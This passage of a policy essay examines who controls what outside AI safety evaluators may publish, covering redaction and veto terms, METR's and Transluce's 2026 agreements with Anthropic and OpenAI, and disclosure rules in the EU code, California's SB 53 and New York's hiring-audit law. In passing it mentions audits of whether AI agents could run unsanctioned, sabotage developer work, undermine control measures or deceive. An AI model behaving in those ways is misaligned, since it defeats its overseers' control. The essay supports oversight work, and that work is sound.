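Publication can press a company to repair its faults. Homewood and colleagues expect that even a summary could do this, but warn that a company may have little incentive to act if it only announces that a review took place. Anthropic's quick repair suggests that a private warning can be enough when a fix is easy. In the invented case, the repair competed with a launch, and the company still refuses to give safety staff the power to order repairs. Customers and employees can press it to reconsider only if they know about the refusal, though they don't need to know the technical cause of the fault.

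Readers need more detail to check the auditor's reasoning. Those who know that the auditor compared the monitoring records with a separate log of the agents' work can ask whether that log was complete, while those who see only "AAL-2" have to trust the auditor. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry, ISED, includes a clear view of an evaluation's quality and limits among its reasons for openness. A long report can still fail to provide that view, as the omissions that Staufer and colleagues found in evaluation reports show. The need to check is a good reason to publish the methods, details of the auditor's access and much of the evidence. Some checks require the dangerous material itself, however, and for those it is better to give a second auditor the unredacted report, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, than to publish it.

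Other developers also need to learn from the finding, and they may need the technical cause that the public report omits. Their need is a better argument for a private exchange between developers, such as the one Kolt and colleagues proposed, than for telling everyone. A company might be more willing to share if its name were removed. But there are only a few frontier developers, and Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that readers may be able to work out the name from the tests described.

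The remaining argument for publication is that regulators may not act on what they read. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a government could study the details and vouch for a review to everyone else, much as bank examiners do. Kolt and colleagues say a government body in this role would need good information security, technical skill, legal authority and independence from outside pressure. They think governments still have to build this combination. If a regulator read about the eight-week delay and did nothing, people could object only if the public version of the report mentioned it.

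## Who decides what is withheld, and what has happened in practice?

In the invented case, whether the public reads about the eight-week delay depends mostly on the contract between the developer and the evaluator. Such a contract can give the developer any of four powers over the report.

A redaction right lets the developer remove certain kinds of information before publication. If the right covers only technical details, the manager's decision stays in the report, but if it covers everything non-public, the developer can remove the decision too, because nobody outside the company knew about it. A veto lets the developer stop the whole report, and the public may never learn that there was one. A right to delay publication works like a veto if it has no end date. Editorial control is the final say over a report's conclusions and wording. A company that had it could change "managers knew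 for eight weeks" to "the company found and closed a gap" without leaving a visible redaction.

A tiered scheme can still work if the developer has the right to redact, because someone else can hold the unredacted version and judge the cuts. If the developer can veto release, some readers may get no version, and if it has editorial control, they may get conclusions that the evaluator never reached.

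### From written approval to advance notice

As recently as 2025, OpenAI could veto what its outside testers published. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts, which required testers to submit any publication for written approval. The contracts treated OpenAI's unreleased models, all their outputs, the testers' own work and the terms of the agreement as confidential. Read literally, these terms required testers to get OpenAI's permission even to tell readers about the veto. One excerpt was less strict and let researchers publish results from models already on general release.

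OpenAI said it reviewed publications to protect confidential information and check facts, and it listed reports by METR and Apollo Research published after such reviews. It did not say how many publications it had refused or changed. A right to comment on drafts would have been enough for checking facts.

METR obtained better terms for a study of four companies in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments.

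A company could also withdraw without METR disclosing it, as long as it had not yet approved any of its non-public information for the report. Readers therefore cannot know whether a fifth company started and withdrew. Companies could have their non-public information removed or anonymized, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the loss highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

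METR also acknowledged feeling pressure to keep good relations with the companies, which it depends on. It therefore set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question. METR stands by its conclusions, and dropping a weak claim is often good practice. Still, a contract that guarantees editorial control cannot prevent an auditor from holding back because it wants the company to cooperate again.

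METR had a different task when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, because Anthropic wrote the main document and METR commented on it. To review a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work, METR (2026) received the unredacted text and discussed the cuts Anthropic made for the public version. In a later review of another Anthropic report, METR drew on a draft of the company's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages missing from the public version. It tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had influenced its view. These reviews are a small-scale form of tiered disclosure, in which a reader with access to the fuller text comments publicly on what the public version leaves out.

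### The negotiations of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But in October Reuters, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish.

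According to those sources, the companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take secrets to rivals. The two sides discussed having company staff watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Both measures address this fear directly. Control over the published report does much less to prevent leaks, because an evaluator could pass secrets to a rival privately.

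*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved beyond that position. Anthropic replied that the account did not fit all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could say when the cuts were large.

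The sources were anonymous and described bargaining positions, which often change before anyone signs. But Anthropic confirmed in its reply that it kept a veto over some evaluators. Its reason is understandable for a first engagement, since a new evaluator may misread what it finds. But the veto also means that a new evaluator has to please the company before it is free to criticise the company.

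### What Anthropic allowed METR to publish

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would therefore look closely on the public's behalf and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

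Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, sets out the publication terms. Anthropic cannot veto a METR report. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and its model architecture. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it does not reveal what they cover. The right to judge the redactions is unusually strong, since it lets an evaluator accuse the company of redacting too much.

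Three weeks later METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The redaction terms were broader and let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether the findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

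Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a better reason than ordinary trade secrecy, because if the danger is that AI research is moving too fast, publishing a working method for speeding it up could add to the danger. But the same reason would cover almost anything a competitor might find useful, and outsiders cannot test it. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing their contents.

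The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both significantly uncertain about it. A trusted reader can pass on a clear result in one sentence, but when the result is unclear, other experts would want to weigh the evidence themselves and might disagree. Cotra (2026) had made a similar argument in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She wrote that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and that companies seldom make claims about this that an auditor could mark true or false. She therefore wants the evidence itself made public, arguing that a field that relies on private judgement cannot develop good standards.

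METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows some of what an outside reader can still contribute. Anthropic published its August risk report with redactions and gave METR a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

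The public sentence contained nothing false, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. A company can change the impression a report gives by cutting a number and keeping the sentence around it, which is close to what editorial control would allow. In this case, METR corrected the impression. It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

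### OpenAI's pilot agreements

Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, carried out the Hugging Face investigation under a broad redaction right. OpenAI later negotiated more detailed agreements. On 16 November, it announced work with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The evaluators publish their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

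Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is spending six weeks checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. It has editorial control, but OpenAI sees the report first and may request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say whether this affected its conclusions. It will also list the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

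A second restriction, which may matter more, is that Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it can examine at least one of them. OpenAI's 2025 contracts treated unreleased models in much the same way. The public would therefore learn nothing from the part of the assessment most relevant to risks that arise before release.

The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body above the company's managers will read about the internal models. The committee can also hear disputes over redactions after OpenAI's contact person and executives have heard them. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but it is part of the OpenAI organisation, unlike the arbitrator that Brundage and colleagues proposed.

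Apollo Research negotiated different limits. Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the measures that keep them under control, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under the publication terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

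Apollo also cannot publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule guards against rumour and honest misunderstanding. Suppose the engineer in the monitoring case mentions the early warning over lunch. Apollo could publish it after finding the engineer's message in the company's records. If no message exists, OpenAI decides whether Apollo can publish it, although Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to attest. This seriously limits what Apollo can publish about how a company makes decisions, because conversations are often the best evidence.

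Mowshowitz notes from OpenAI's description that Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, writes its assessments mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns. He thinks this looks much like contract work.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme disappointed many safety researchers, who say it falls far short of what the company promised. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the agreements do not provide the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. These complaints are mainly about what evaluators can see. The terms on publication are clearly better than they were a year earlier, when OpenAI demanded written approval.

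Transluce will record its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum operating conditions for evaluators. If others do the same, readers could compare the terms of different assessments without piecing them together from blog posts and press reports. This would be particularly useful for a term like "editorial control", which Transluce has even though OpenAI can have evidence removed from its report.

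### Disclosure required by law or by a public code

A developer can negotiate different contract terms with its next evaluator, but public rules are harder to change. Under two existing sets of these rules, governments already receive more information than the public does.

| | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Government | The EU's AI Office receives a report on each model's serious risks, with any available reports by outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality duties allow | The state's Office of Emergency Services receives regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, which are exempt from public-records requests |
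| Public | A summary, if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks | The developer's safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model that summarises its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators |
| Permitted cuts | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards | Whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws |

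Companies choose whether to sign the European code, while SB 53 has bound large frontier developers since January 2026. Neither gives the public a right to an auditor's full report, and SB 53 doesn't require an audit. Under the European code, when a developer passes evaluators' reports to the AI Office, the evaluators are meant to keep control over the publication of their findings.

Under California's SB 53, a company that redacts a published document must describe the kind of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. It must also keep the original for five years. METR had to negotiate for something similar, but its arrangement allowed METR itself to describe Anthropic's redactions.

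New York City's Local Law 144 offers some evidence of what happens when companies also decide whether a duty to publish applies to them. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to get a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias and post the results. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to job applicants from 13.

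The other 373 may not have broken the law, since some may have used no such tool and others may have decided that theirs had too little influence on decisions to count. Outsiders could not tell these employers from those that ignored the rule, which is why the researchers call the result "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8 when comparing how often the tools favoured different groups. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. The researchers suggest that employers' discretion may explain this pattern too, since a company with a bad result has a reason to conclude that the law does not cover it.

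The New York figures cannot predict how many AI developers would publish, because there are only a few frontier developers, and journalists and rivals would probably notice a missing report. But developers still have some of the same discretion. A signatory to the European code is the first to judge whether a public summary is necessary. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Outsiders can often estimate a company's revenue, but Anthropic calls computing power commercially sensitive. The rules could at least require a company that considers a model exempt to say so publicly and give its reason, so that outsiders could distinguish an exemption from a missing report.
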